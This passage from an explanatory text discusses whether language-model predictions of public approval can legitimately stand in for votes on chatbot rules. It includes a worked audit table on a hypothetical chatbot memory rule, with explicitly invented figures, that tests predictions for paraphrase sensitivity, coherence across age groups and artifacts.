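The strongest reply is that people wouldn't necessarily take part in the decision otherwise. Few people would attend hundreds of meetings about minor chatbot rules, so without predictions the company might decide alone. Lazar and Manuali accept much of this. They see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots, and say equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses its coercive power. They also acknowledge that elected politicians often represent voters badly, and think AI representatives are at least worth an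 experiment.

Their argument is therefore much stronger against replacing a vote with predictions than against using predictions to draft rules that people later approve or reject. An audit should record which use the company plans, because the same prediction may be acceptable for one and not the other.

### A completed audit

The table below applies these ideas to the rule on chatbot memory, which has a predicted approval of 58% among Americans aged 18 to 29. The rule and all the figures are invented. The company wants this age group's considered view. Harmless paraphrases shift the prediction by up to 3 points, so the auditor uses 3 points as the tolerance unless a survey provides a better one.

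The second row adds a coherence test. The predictor gives 58% for people aged 18 to 29, 50% for those aged 30 to 64, and 41% for those aged 65 and over.

Recording dissent lets readers see which verdicts depend on a disputed choice. One reviewer also objects to the whole audit because the company plans to adopt the rule without a vote. That objection belongs at the top of the record, since no test result could resolve it.

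| Edit and result | Target quantity | Expected relation | Reference | Tolerance | Verdict | Recorded dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label becomes "aged 65 and over": down 17 points | Approval among older people | Falls by about 12 points | Survey of 500 people in each age group | 6 points, the survey's margin of error | Narrow pass | The survey is too small. With 5,000 people per group and the same gap, the margin would be 2 points and the predictor would fail |
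| Label becomes "all adults": rises to 64% | Approval among all adults | Between 41% and 58% | Arithmetic | 3 points | Fault in at least one of the four predictions | The age-group predictions may still be usable if surveys support them |
| "Remember" becomes "store", with "unless the user objects": down 8 points | Considered approval of the reworded rule | Unknown, since it may be a different proposal | Split-sample test in which real approval also fell by 8 points | None set | No verdict | This should pass, because the prediction matches what people did |
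| "Disapprove" listed first: down 6 points | Considered approval of the original rule | No change | The rule is identical | 3 points | Artifact | In a survey forecast, a fall of 4 points would be correct and this would pass |
| Ten copies of a letter against the rule: down 11 points | Considered approval among all Americans aged 18 to 29 | No change | Records that trace all ten copies to one account | 3 points | Artifact | The account may belong to a group that submitted letters for ten real people, who should count in any tally of participants |
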